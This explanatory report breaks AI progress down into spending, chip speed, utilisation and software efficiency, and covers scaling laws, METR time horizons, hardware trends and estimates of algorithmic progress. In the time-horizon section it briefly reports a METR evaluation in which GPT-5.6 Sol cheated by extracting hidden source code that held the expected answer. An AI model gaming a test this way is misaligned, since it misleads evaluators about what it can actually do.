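# Where AI progress comes from: algorithms, hardware and the speed of redesign

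## What has to be estimated, and the quantities used

Artificial intelligence systems improve because companies buy more computer chips, chip designers make each chip faster, researchers find better algorithms and assemble better data, and developers learn to get more out of models after training. A forecaster predicting AI progress over the next few years has to separate these sources because each has its own growth rate and limits, and because some can be changed faster than others. For example, rewriting a prompt takes far less time than redesigning a chip.

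OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, shows the difficulty. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, the new model scored 5.2 percentage points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI had cut its price per token (a word or piece of a word) by only 20%. If the cost figures follow those list prices, the new model used at most about 42% as many tokens on the test (0.33 ÷ 0.80), so most of the saving came from using fewer tokens rather than from the lower price. The figures don't show why the model needed fewer tokens. More training, a better training method or better data could each have this effect. A forecaster has to estimate how much of such a gain came from each source, and which sources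 could soon produce another.

### The parts of an AI system

An AI chip, usually a graphics processor or a similar chip, carries out many multiplications and additions in parallel. Researchers count these as floating-point operations, or FLOP. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a particular chip. The arithmetic units often sit idle while numbers travel to them from memory, so a kernel written to reduce this waiting can finish the same calculation much sooner on the same chip.

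The model is a neural network, a long chain of such calculations whose outcome depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Its architecture is how those calculations are arranged. Before 2017, the leading architecture for text was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. An LSTM is recurrent, meaning it processes text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. Adjustable gates control what stays in the summary. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, so a chip cannot work on all positions in a text at once. Details from far back also tend to fade.

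The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, processes each token by drawing directly on the earlier tokens rather than on a running summary of them. This operation, called attention, gives the earlier tokens weights that depend on their content. During training, a chip can process every position in a text at the same time, but the computation that attention requires grows with the square of the text's length.

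Developers train a modern model in two stages. In pre-training, they run large amounts of text through the network, compare its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. In post-training, they use worked examples, human preferences or problems with checkable answers to shape the model's behaviour and skills. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. The model runs inside a harness, or scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools such as a web browser, and the program that passes text between the model and the tools. Changing the harness alone can change a score substantially. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzle environments, with a neutral standard harness and 99.9% with a proprietary one.

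### Training compute, compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

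Better algorithms or data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. The compute-equivalent gain puts a number on the saving. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C and without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same C and with the improvement.
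3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach p*.
4. Divide: the gain is C′/C.

One of Davidson and colleagues' cases is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so its gain on those tests is above 20. On question answering, it beat a larger model that had taken only about 7 times as much. Both numbers are lower bounds because Davidson and colleagues used only published results.

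Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a fixed reference method. If this year's method has a gain of 3 over last year's, a 10²⁵ FLOP run using this year's method is equivalent to a 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP run using last year's. The reference method has to be named, because the same model has a different effective compute when measured against a 2012 method than against a 2023 one.

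Software progress means reaching the same capability with less compute, whether through algorithms, data or training methods. Algorithmic progress is the part that comes from algorithms, but much of the literature calls both "algorithmic progress". One author, giving a personal view in the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, thinks this is probably a misnomer, because better data may account for most of the gain. Ho and colleagues concede that their method cannot separate better data from better use of the same data.

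### The accounting identity

Four factors multiply to give the effective compute of a training run:

effective compute = spending × peak operations per dollar × utilisation × software efficiency

The first three give ordinary training compute. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real workload achieves, and software efficiency is the compute-equivalent gain over the reference method. As an illustration with round figures, suppose a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second rents for $2 an hour. A dollar then buys 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations at peak speed, or 7.2 × 10¹⁷ at 40% utilisation. A $100 million run therefore uses 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a software efficiency of 3 raises its effective compute to about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

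The identity holds by definition. It is useful because growth factors multiply. If training compute grows 4× in a year and software efficiency grows 3×, effective compute grows 12×, or 144× over two such years. A forecaster can use logarithms to calculate each factor's share of the growth. Compute's share is ln 4 / ln 12, or 56%, and software's is the remaining 44%.

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) do this calculation with three factors. Compute per dollar grows about 1.5× a year, investment in compute hardware 2.5× and algorithmic efficiency 3×. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. On a logarithmic scale, better hardware accounts for 17% of that growth, spending 38% and algorithms 45%. They leave out utilisation, which amounts to assuming it is constant. They also use total hardware investment, and a single run's budget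 grows at that rate only if the largest run keeps a constant share of the hardware stock. That share seems to have stayed roughly constant, since 1.5 × 2.5 is 3.75 and the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4× a year over the past decade.

Each improvement should be counted under only one factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that FlashAttention, a kernel that computes attention with less traffic to and from memory, shortens training without changing the FLOP count. It therefore belongs under utilisation, and including it under software efficiency as well would count it twice.

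Many estimates of software progress are given as a halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed for a fixed performance falls by half. A halving time of h months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2^(12/h). The central estimate of Ho and colleagues, about 8 months, gives 2^1.5, or 2.8× a year, which other authors often round to 3×. Their 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly factors from 5.3× down to 1.8×. A yearly factor of g corresponds to a halving time of 12 × ln 2 / ln g months, so 3× a year is a halving every 7.6 months and 10× a year is a halving every 3.6 months.

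### Scaling laws

Effective compute would be of little use if more compute did not improve models in a predictable way. A scaling law describes that relation. It usually concerns the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Ho and colleagues start from the form that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to data. E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are penalties for a finite model and finite data. When developers balance N and D well, the two penalties combine into a single term in a power of compute, C, giving L = E + k/C^γ, where k is another constant.

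The exponent γ is small, and forecasts are sensitive to it. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 on small transformers, compared with 0.154 in Hoffmann's work, which used different data and a different tokenizer. A year of 12× growth in effective compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by about 21% with the lower exponent and 32% with the higher one. Halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times the compute with the lower exponent and 90 times with the higher one.

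Ho and colleagues add software progress to the law by multiplying N and D each by an exponential function of time, which gives an "effective" number of parameters and of tokens. Software progress is usually pictured as shifting the curve of capability against the logarithm of compute sideways by the same factor at every level of compute. This is a simplification, because some innovations change the slope of the curve instead, so their gain depends on how much compute a developer uses.

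### Two yardsticks of capability

Loss is a poor guide to how useful a model is in practice. Two other measures are better guides. The first is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

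METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates a model's time horizon. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the work and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task, fits a logistic curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they finish. Success rates also vary among tasks near the horizon. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

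The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and computers can score them. METR times people who lack background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for an experienced colleague.

Measurement has become harder at the top of the range. In May 2026 METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating, such as a run in which the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information, says the update puts recent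 models at about a human work week, with a doubling every 3.6 months. That would be 10× a year, though the figure is secondhand.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such numbers greatly overstate what AI accomplishes on real research tasks. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. METR itself reports that agents do worse on messier tasks. The horizon is therefore safer for comparing models than for judging how much of a job a model can take over.

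The second yardstick deals with the short life of benchmarks, the standard tests of the field. Models tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years, by Epoch AI's reckoning, after which it no longer separates them. The Epoch Capabilities Index joins many benchmarks into one scale, by a method that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

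score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. These symbols are unrelated to those in the scaling law. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when C equals D. Epoch AI fits all three together from benchmark scores alone, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

How much a ten-point rise in the index raises a model's expected score depends on the benchmark. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, so a rise from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. The fit uses neither training compute nor release dates, so a forecaster can plot the index against either without circular reasoning.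 An article in Epoch AI's newsletter suggests measuring capability by the index or the logarithm of the time horizon, for which a straight line against the logarithm of compute is a sensible first approximation.

### Where effective compute falls short

The ratio C′/C is defined only if the old method could reach the new performance with enough compute, which is not always true. A model without a web browser cannot report yesterday's news, however long it is pre-trained. For a change of this kind, a finite compute-equivalent gain reflects the choice of test as much as the change itself. The extreme case in the survey by Davidson and colleagues is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on human demonstrations and preferences. It showed a gain above 3,900 at following instructions, a gain above 130 on some other language benchmarks, and no gain on many more. There is no natural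 way to weight these results into a single number.

Other changes bring benefits that training FLOP do not measure. Gundlach and colleagues point to certain normalisation methods and learning-rate schedules that save little compute but make training more stable and more likely to succeed. They also cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which produce long intermediate working before they answer, was equivalent to using about 10× the pre-training compute. Part of that gain comes from shifting compute from training to inference, where reasoning models use much more.

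Distillation, the training of one model on another's output, causes a different problem. The smaller model can reach a given level with far less training compute, not counting the compute that went into its teacher. An article in Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of a developer whose largest run so far is 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation lets that developer reproduce existing capabilities with less compute, but it does not make higher ones reachable at 10²⁵ FLOP, as a true threefold gain in effective compute would.

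## Measuring hardware progress

Two factors in the accounting identity, peak operations per dollar and utilisation, depend on hardware. Comparisons usually start with Nvidia's chips because they account for most spending on AI chips. The K20X, a graphics processor introduced in 2012, had a peak of 3.94 trillion operations a second. The H100, which dominated AI training a decade later, has a listed peak of 4,000 trillion, so peak speed doubled about once a year. But Rahman finds in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that the 16-bit speed of AI chips grew by only 36% a year, or about 22× over a decade. The two figures differ mainly because the larger one includes gains from simpler number formats, specialised matrix circuits and a technique for skipping zeros.

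### How a chip generation gains speed

As manufacturers shrink transistors, designers can fit more arithmetic units into the same area, and each operation takes less energy. Energy matters as much as area because cooling limits how much power a chip can draw.

Designers also use less precise numbers. Graphics and scientific programs usually need 32 or 64 bits for each number, but neural networks can work with fewer, so AI chips moved to 16 bits, then 8, then 4. A multiplier circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the bits in each cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter. It also halves the memory each number takes.

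Before a chip can multiply anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, estimates in his slides *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) that these steps take 30 picojoules in 45-nanometre technology, while a single 16-bit multiply-and-add takes only 1.5. In 2017 Nvidia added an instruction that multiplies two small tables of numbers and adds the result to a third. It performs 128 operations, which take 110 picojoules, with the same 30 picojoules of overhead. Nvidia calls the circuits that do this tensor cores.

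Sparsity relies on many of a network's parameters being close to zero. The developer sets two out of every four to exactly zero and retrains the rest to compensate, and the chip then skips the zeros. This doubles the chip's listed peak performance, but only networks pruned to that pattern benefit.

A die is a single piece of silicon, and it can be no larger than the area that circuit-printing machines can expose at once. Nvidia's B200 gets around this limit by joining two dies of the maximum size in one package, which software treats as a single chip.

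Faster memory and faster links between chips can help a workload reach more of a chip's peak speed, though they don't raise the peak itself. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and the arithmetic units, rose from 3.4 terabytes a second on the H100 to 8 on the B200. The bandwidth of NVLink, Nvidia's connection between chips, doubled from 0.9 to 1.8 terabytes a second. Large models do not fit on one chip, so they are split across several, which must constantly exchange intermediate results over these links.

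### Dally's breakdown of the thousandfold gain

Dally divided the gain from the K20X to the H100 into four factors and later extended the comparison to the B200 in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024).

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100, 10 years | K20X to B200, 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
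| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Two dies instead of one | none | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

Dally rounds the last product to 5,000. Both totals compare the K20X's 32-bit speed with a newer chip's 8-bit or 4-bit speed using sparsity. A developer who trains in 16 bits without sparsity gets about 1,000 trillion operations a second from an H100, or roughly 250 times the K20X's speed.

Sources also disagree on how much each factor contributed. The Next Platform, a trade publication, credits lower precision with 4× and architecture with 100×. Dally's figure of 16× for lower precision follows the energy of a multiplication, which falls by a factor of four each time the number of bits is halved. On the H100 itself, going from 16 to 8 bits only doubles the speed, which favours the 4× figure.

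The B200 already works with 4-bit numbers, so two more halvings would reach a single bit. They would make chips another 4× faster if speed doubles each time, or 16× if speed rises as fast as the energy per multiplication falls. The obstacle is accuracy, since a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Nvidia's 4-bit format gives each group of 16 numbers a shared scale, which adds half a bit per number. It also clips extreme values, so the available values are closer together where most of the parameters lie. Dally (2026), in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, estimates that this clipping makes four bits almost as accurate as six. He also doubts that one bit is the minimum, because a compression method called arithmetic coding can store common symbols in less than one bit each. That would save memory and data movement, but a chip would normally have to decode the numbers before multiplying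 them, so the arithmetic might not become more efficient.

More complex instructions can bring little further improvement. Dally puts the overhead on current chips at about 11%, so removing it would gain roughly 12%. Sparsity might yield another doubling if networks can work with fewer non-zero parameters, or if chips also skip zeros in the intermediate results. Dally lists both as future directions, though he spent four or five years looking for a practical way to exploit sparsity before settling on the two-in-four pattern.

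Wire spacing shrank by less than 3× between the "28 nanometre" and "4 nanometre" manufacturing processes, although the names suggest a sevenfold reduction. Dally expects diminishing returns from further shrinking. Companies can keep adding dies to a package, but each one adds cost and power. By Dally's figures, speed rose 5,000× while operations per watt rose 1,250×, so the newer chip draws about four times as much power.

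In 2024 Dally expected a further tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. At one doubling a year, that gain would take a little over three years. His estimate is rough, and he is an executive of the company that sells the chips. He also concedes that the easy improvements have already been made.

The trend is called Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In a 2018 speech quoted in *There's a new law going on*, he claimed that molecular simulations had become 25× faster in five years, compared with 10× under Moore's law. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would actually give 5.7×. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's own blog, applies the name to Dally's thousandfold gain. Much of that gain came from changes that designers cannot repeat,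 so continuing the trend requires new ideas that yield similar gains. The rapid past progress is weak evidence that such ideas exist.

### Four measures of hardware progress

Forecasters often confuse peak speed, speed per dollar, speed per watt and total installed compute. A company with a fixed budget cares about speed per dollar, and one with a fixed power supply cares about speed per watt. Installed compute also grows when companies buy more chips of the same kind.

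*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated growth rates from 57 clusters that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, each among the world's ten fastest when it started. Epoch AI's data pages give more recent figures. In these pages, an H100-equivalent is computing power equal to one H100's peak.

| Measure | Growth per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
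| Peak speed per chip in leading clusters (16-bit) | 1.6× | 2019–2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Speed per dollar of chips sold | 1.49× | 2023–2025 | Epoch AI |
| Speed per watt of leading clusters | 1.34× | 2019–2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Power needs of leading clusters | 2.0× | 2019–2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Total speed of leading clusters | 2.5× | 2019–2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Computing power at the largest single site | 3.3× | since August 2024 | Epoch AI |
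| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| World stock of AI computing power | 3× | 2025 | Epoch AI |

The clusters' 2.5× annual growth comes equally from chip count and speed per chip, which each rose 1.6× a year. Chips in these clusters improved faster than AI chips in general, whose 16-bit speed rose 1.38× a year, probably because the leading clusters use the best chips available. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so a few missing systems could change the measured growth rates.

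Clusters grew more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs, which rose 4.2× a year between 2018 and 2024. Two differences explain the gap. Company-owned clusters grew faster than public ones, at 3.0× a year when Pilz and colleagues measure each at its fastest number format. The duration of the largest training runs also grew 1.4× a year, and 3.0 × 1.4 is 4.2.

The growth rate of speed per dollar depends heavily on the dates chosen. Epoch AI earlier put it at 30% a year, and the clusters in the table imply about the same, since their hardware cost rose 1.9× a year while their speed rose 2.5×. The newer figure of 49% has a 90% confidence interval of 36–66%. Speed per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. A trend that starts just before a new generation and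 ends just after it will look steeper than one that spans several. Epoch AI also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, which makes the chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports a faster rate for the most efficient chips on their own, 40% a year compared with 34% for clusters. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the record in power capacity. These rates are equal to 3.3× and 2.3× a year, so computing power per watt must have grown about 1.4× a year, which supports the 40% figure.

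The 2.5× in the table is growth in the computing power that manufacturers sell each quarter, not in the installed stock, and it is down from about 6× in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

### When memory sets the limit

The roofline model predicts how fast a chip can run a particular workload. Its main input is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it moves from memory:

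attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph of speed against arithmetic intensity, this gives a line that slopes upward and then turns flat at peak speed, like the outline of a roof. The line turns flat where arithmetic intensity equals peak speed divided by memory bandwidth. For an H100 in 16 bits, that is 10¹⁵ ÷ (3.4 × 10¹²), or about 294 operations per byte. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of computations below that intensity, and the arithmetic units limit the speed of those above it.

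The A100, the generation before the H100, has its corner at 156 operations per byte. Slides hosted by ACM, a society for computing professionals, list its peak at 312 trillion operations a second and its bandwidth at 2 terabytes a second. Moving from the A100 to the H100 speeds up a workload with very high arithmetic intensity by 3.2×, one at 200 operations per byte by 2.2×, and one with very low intensity by 1.7×. A single figure for "hardware progress" can therefore be badly wrong for a given use.

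Language models produce both kinds of workload. When a model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens together, so the chip uses each parameter it loads from memory for thousands of tokens. Arithmetic speed then limits performance, as it usually does in training. When the model writes its answer, it produces one token at a time, and the chip has to load every parameter again for each token. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes one operation per byte. An H100 serving one user this way reaches 3.4 trillion operations a second, or about 0.3% of its peak.

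Serving many users together helps, because the chip can load each parameter once and use it for all of them. In this simple calculation, reaching the corner takes about 294 users. The real number is higher, because the chip must also load each user's stored context, which users cannot share. Lower precision helps even when memory is the limit, because numbers with fewer bits take less time to load. At 8 bits, a model with 70 billion parameters occupies 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read that about 49 times a second, so a single user gets at most 49 tokens a second, compared with about 24 at 16 bits if the model is split across two chips that take turns.

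### From purchase price to operations delivered

In 2025 an H100 cost about $26,000. Suppose its owner runs it continuously for four years (1.26 × 10⁸ seconds) at 40% utilisation, the average Pilz and colleagues assume for large training runs.

1. Peak speed in 16 bits without sparsity is 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 40% utilisation delivers 4 × 10¹⁴.
2. Over four years the chip performs about 5 × 10²² operations.
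3. Divided by the price of the chip, this is 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar.
4. The chip also needs processors, switches and a network. Pilz and colleagues estimate that xAI's Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion in hardware, or $35,000 per chip.
5. Colossus needs about 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, four years of electricity cost about $4,200.
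6. The total is $39,200 per chip, which leaves 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar.

The same calculation with the advertised peak of 4 × 10¹⁵, full utilisation and the price of the chip alone would give 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per dollar, fifteen times as much. Even the lower figure leaves out the building, the staff and any idle time. These costs, along with the cloud company's profit, help explain why the rented chip in the earlier example delivered only 7.2 × 10¹⁷.

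Low utilisation can cancel much of a new chip's gain in peak speed per dollar. Nvidia's GB300 offers 2.3 times the peak speed per dollar of an H100. If early software reached 20% utilisation on the GB300, against 40% on the H100, the buyer's gain in actual speed per dollar would be about 1.2×.

### Counting a gain twice

The same improvement can look like hardware progress to an outsider and like algorithmic progress to the engineers who worked on it. Byrnes (2026) describes two such cases in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He suspects they help explain why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put algorithmic progress as high as about 4× a year.

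Suppose a company trains on 10,000 chips at 60% utilisation, then expands the cluster to 20,000. The larger cluster spends more time on communication, so utilisation drops to 40%. Engineers then rewrite the software and bring it back to 60%, which to them is a 1.5× gain in training efficiency. Useful compute went from the equivalent of 6,000 chips at full speed to 8,000 after the purchase and 12,000 after the rewrite, so it doubled overall. Multiplying the 2× gain in chips by the 1.5× gain in software gives 3× because it leaves out the drop in utilisation after the purchase.

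Byrnes's other case is a chip that can run a lower-precision format efficiently. The format saves nothing until engineers adapt the training method and the software so that the model loses little quality. If the chip and these changes together cut the cost of training by a factor of 1.3, the chip's higher peak speed per dollar already includes that gain. A forecaster who counts it again as algorithmic progress multiplies 1.3 by 1.3 and gets 1.69×.

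The second case leads to double counting only if the hardware figures already include the gain from lower precision. Dally's totals include it. The figure of 49% a year for speed per dollar does not, because Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits per operation. A chip that doubles its speed by halving the bits therefore scores the same as before. With that series, the forecaster should add the saving from the new format once, under either hardware or software, because leaving it out would understate progress.

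### Whether optimisation has a ceiling

Byrnes uses "optimisations" for work that fits a model to a particular hardware set-up, such as faster kernels, lower precision and better ways of dividing a model among chips. He argues that such work cannot increase efficiency tenfold every two years indefinitely, because utilisation cannot exceed 100% and a number format cannot go below one bit. Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, guesses that for a fixed set-up, engineers could improve on a hasty first version by about 20×, and on a version that has already had many months of work by about 3×.

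Nvidia's experience is consistent with them. Dally reports that six months of software tuning made the H100 between 2.5 and 3 times as fast on standard tests, and that software alone had earlier made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast. A training run at 40% utilisation can become at most 2.5 times as fast through better utilisation, because utilisation cannot exceed 100%.

Byrnes's ceiling holds even though new hardware keeps giving engineers more to optimise, provided that the forecaster compares tuned systems with tuned systems. Suppose each new generation doubles the peak speed, and engineers raise utilisation from 20% to 40% each time. Each tuned generation is then twice as fast as the previous tuned one, so over five generations useful speed rises 32×, exactly as much as the peak. Treating the engineers' five doublings as a separate 32× gain from software, and multiplying the two, would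 wrongly give 1,024×. The engineers' work is still essential, because without it the chips in this example would run at half the speed.

Inference leaves more room for using chips better, because memory often keeps them far below their peak computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×. The remaining factor of 1.8 could have come from faster memory, better links or better software for serving many users together. A forecaster who relied on peak computing power alone would have underestimated the capacity to run agents at the end of that year by more than 40%.

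## Estimating software progress from the record of past models

Chip makers publish peak speeds, but no company publishes software efficiency, the last factor in the accounting identity, so researchers have to infer it from existing models. For each model, they need the training compute, the release date and a measure of capability. They then either hold capability fixed and track how the compute needed to reach it falls over time, or fit an equation in which performance depends on both compute and time.

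### Tracking the least compute that reaches a fixed level

The more direct procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a level of capability, such as a score of 40 on some index.
2. List every model that reaches this level, with its release date and training compute.
3. Go through the list in order of date, and keep a model only if it used less compute than every earlier one.
4. Plot the logarithm of compute against date for the models that remain, and fit a straight line.
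5. Convert the slope into a yearly factor. If the line falls by 1.2 powers of ten a year, the factor is 10^1.2, or about 16×.

Hernandez and Brown made an early estimate of this kind in 2020. Their fixed level was the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the two researchers re-implemented 15 open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. That is 1.7× a year, or a halving about every 16 months. Ho and colleagues cite another comparison by Hernandez and Brown, in which a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less compute. That is 3.9× a year, more than twice the yearly factor for image classification.

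The estimate also depends on the chosen performance level. Early models can reach an easy level with a little more compute, so the saving from better algorithms looks small, but they might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one, which makes the saving look enormous.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, applies the procedure to language models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and left out the least certain ones. He measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and fitted a separate line at every fifth point of the index.

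His twelve lines gave yearly factors from 2.1× to about 30,000×, with a median of 16×. When he averaged the slopes using weights he chose by judgement, he got 57×, rounded to 60× in the title. After considering other research, he put the rate at about 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

The extreme results come from short periods and small numbers of models. The line for a score of 45 covers less than seven months of 2025, during which the fitted compute fell about 330-fold, equivalent to 30,000× over a full year. The line for a score of 10 is based on only three models. It gives 70× a year, but when Scher left out one model at a time, the result ranged from 1.2× to 10 million×. The same test for a score of 15, where the line is based on six models, gave a range of only 8× to 13×.

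Scher also compared two models from one developer. Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 11 times less training compute than Qwen2.5-72B, came out seven and a half months later and scored higher. That is a rate of about 46× a year. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a reasoning model and generated about seven times as many tokens on the index's tests, so part of the saving in training compute came from using more compute for inference. Reasoning doesn't explain the whole saving, because the two models were about equally capable before post-training.

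### Fitting an equation to performance, compute and time

The statistical approach uses all the models, including those that fall between the chosen levels. Erdil and Besiroglu applied it to image classifiers in 2022 and found that the compute needed for a given accuracy on ImageNet halved every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. They attributed 25–70% of the improvement in accuracy to algorithms, 30–55% to compute and 10–30% to data.

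Ho and colleagues adapted the approach to language models by adding time to the scaling law for the loss. With their two rates of progress written as p and q, the equation is

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−p(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−q(Y − Y₀))

As before, L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the irreducible loss. A and B set the size of the penalties for a finite model and finite data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly those penalties shrink as developers add parameters and data. Y is the year a model appeared and Y₀ is a reference year. The rate p measures how quickly better methods reduce the penalty for a finite model when its size stays the same, and q is the corresponding rate for data.

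These constants give the halving time for compute. A network of fixed size becomes as good as one with twice the parameters after T_N = α × ln 2 / p years. A fixed dataset becomes as good as one twice as large after T_D = β × ln 2 / q years. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If, for example, effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8.

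Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using their losses on three standard collections of text. They tried about 90 versions and judged each by how well it predicted the losses of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version has separate values of A and B for each collection, and omits E because they could not determine it from the data. This version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

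That interval assumes the preferred version is right. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten best versions, the median was 7.8 months and the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, or 256× to 1.6× a year. The ten versions predict the data about equally well, so the wider interval better reflects what the data can establish.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total software gain of about 22,000×, while training compute grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, software would then account for 42% of the growth in effective compute. But Ho and colleagues never observed a gain of even 10,000× between two actual models, partly because nobody trained 2014 methods with very large amounts of compute.

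A further difficulty is that developers adopted better algorithms and larger budgets at the same time. If both rise together, a fit can give more credit to one and less to the other with almost no loss of accuracy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Anson Ho and his co-authors published in December 2025, deals with this by estimating the effect of compute separately. It uses the equation

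C = k × ln F + b

C is a model's capability on an index built from many benchmarks, F is its training compute, k is the effect of compute on capability, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The procedure has two steps:

1. Estimate k from families of models that one developer trained with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute.
2. Use this k to calculate b for every model, and measure how much b rises each year among the most capable models. The yearly factor is e^(Δb/k), where Δb is the yearly rise.

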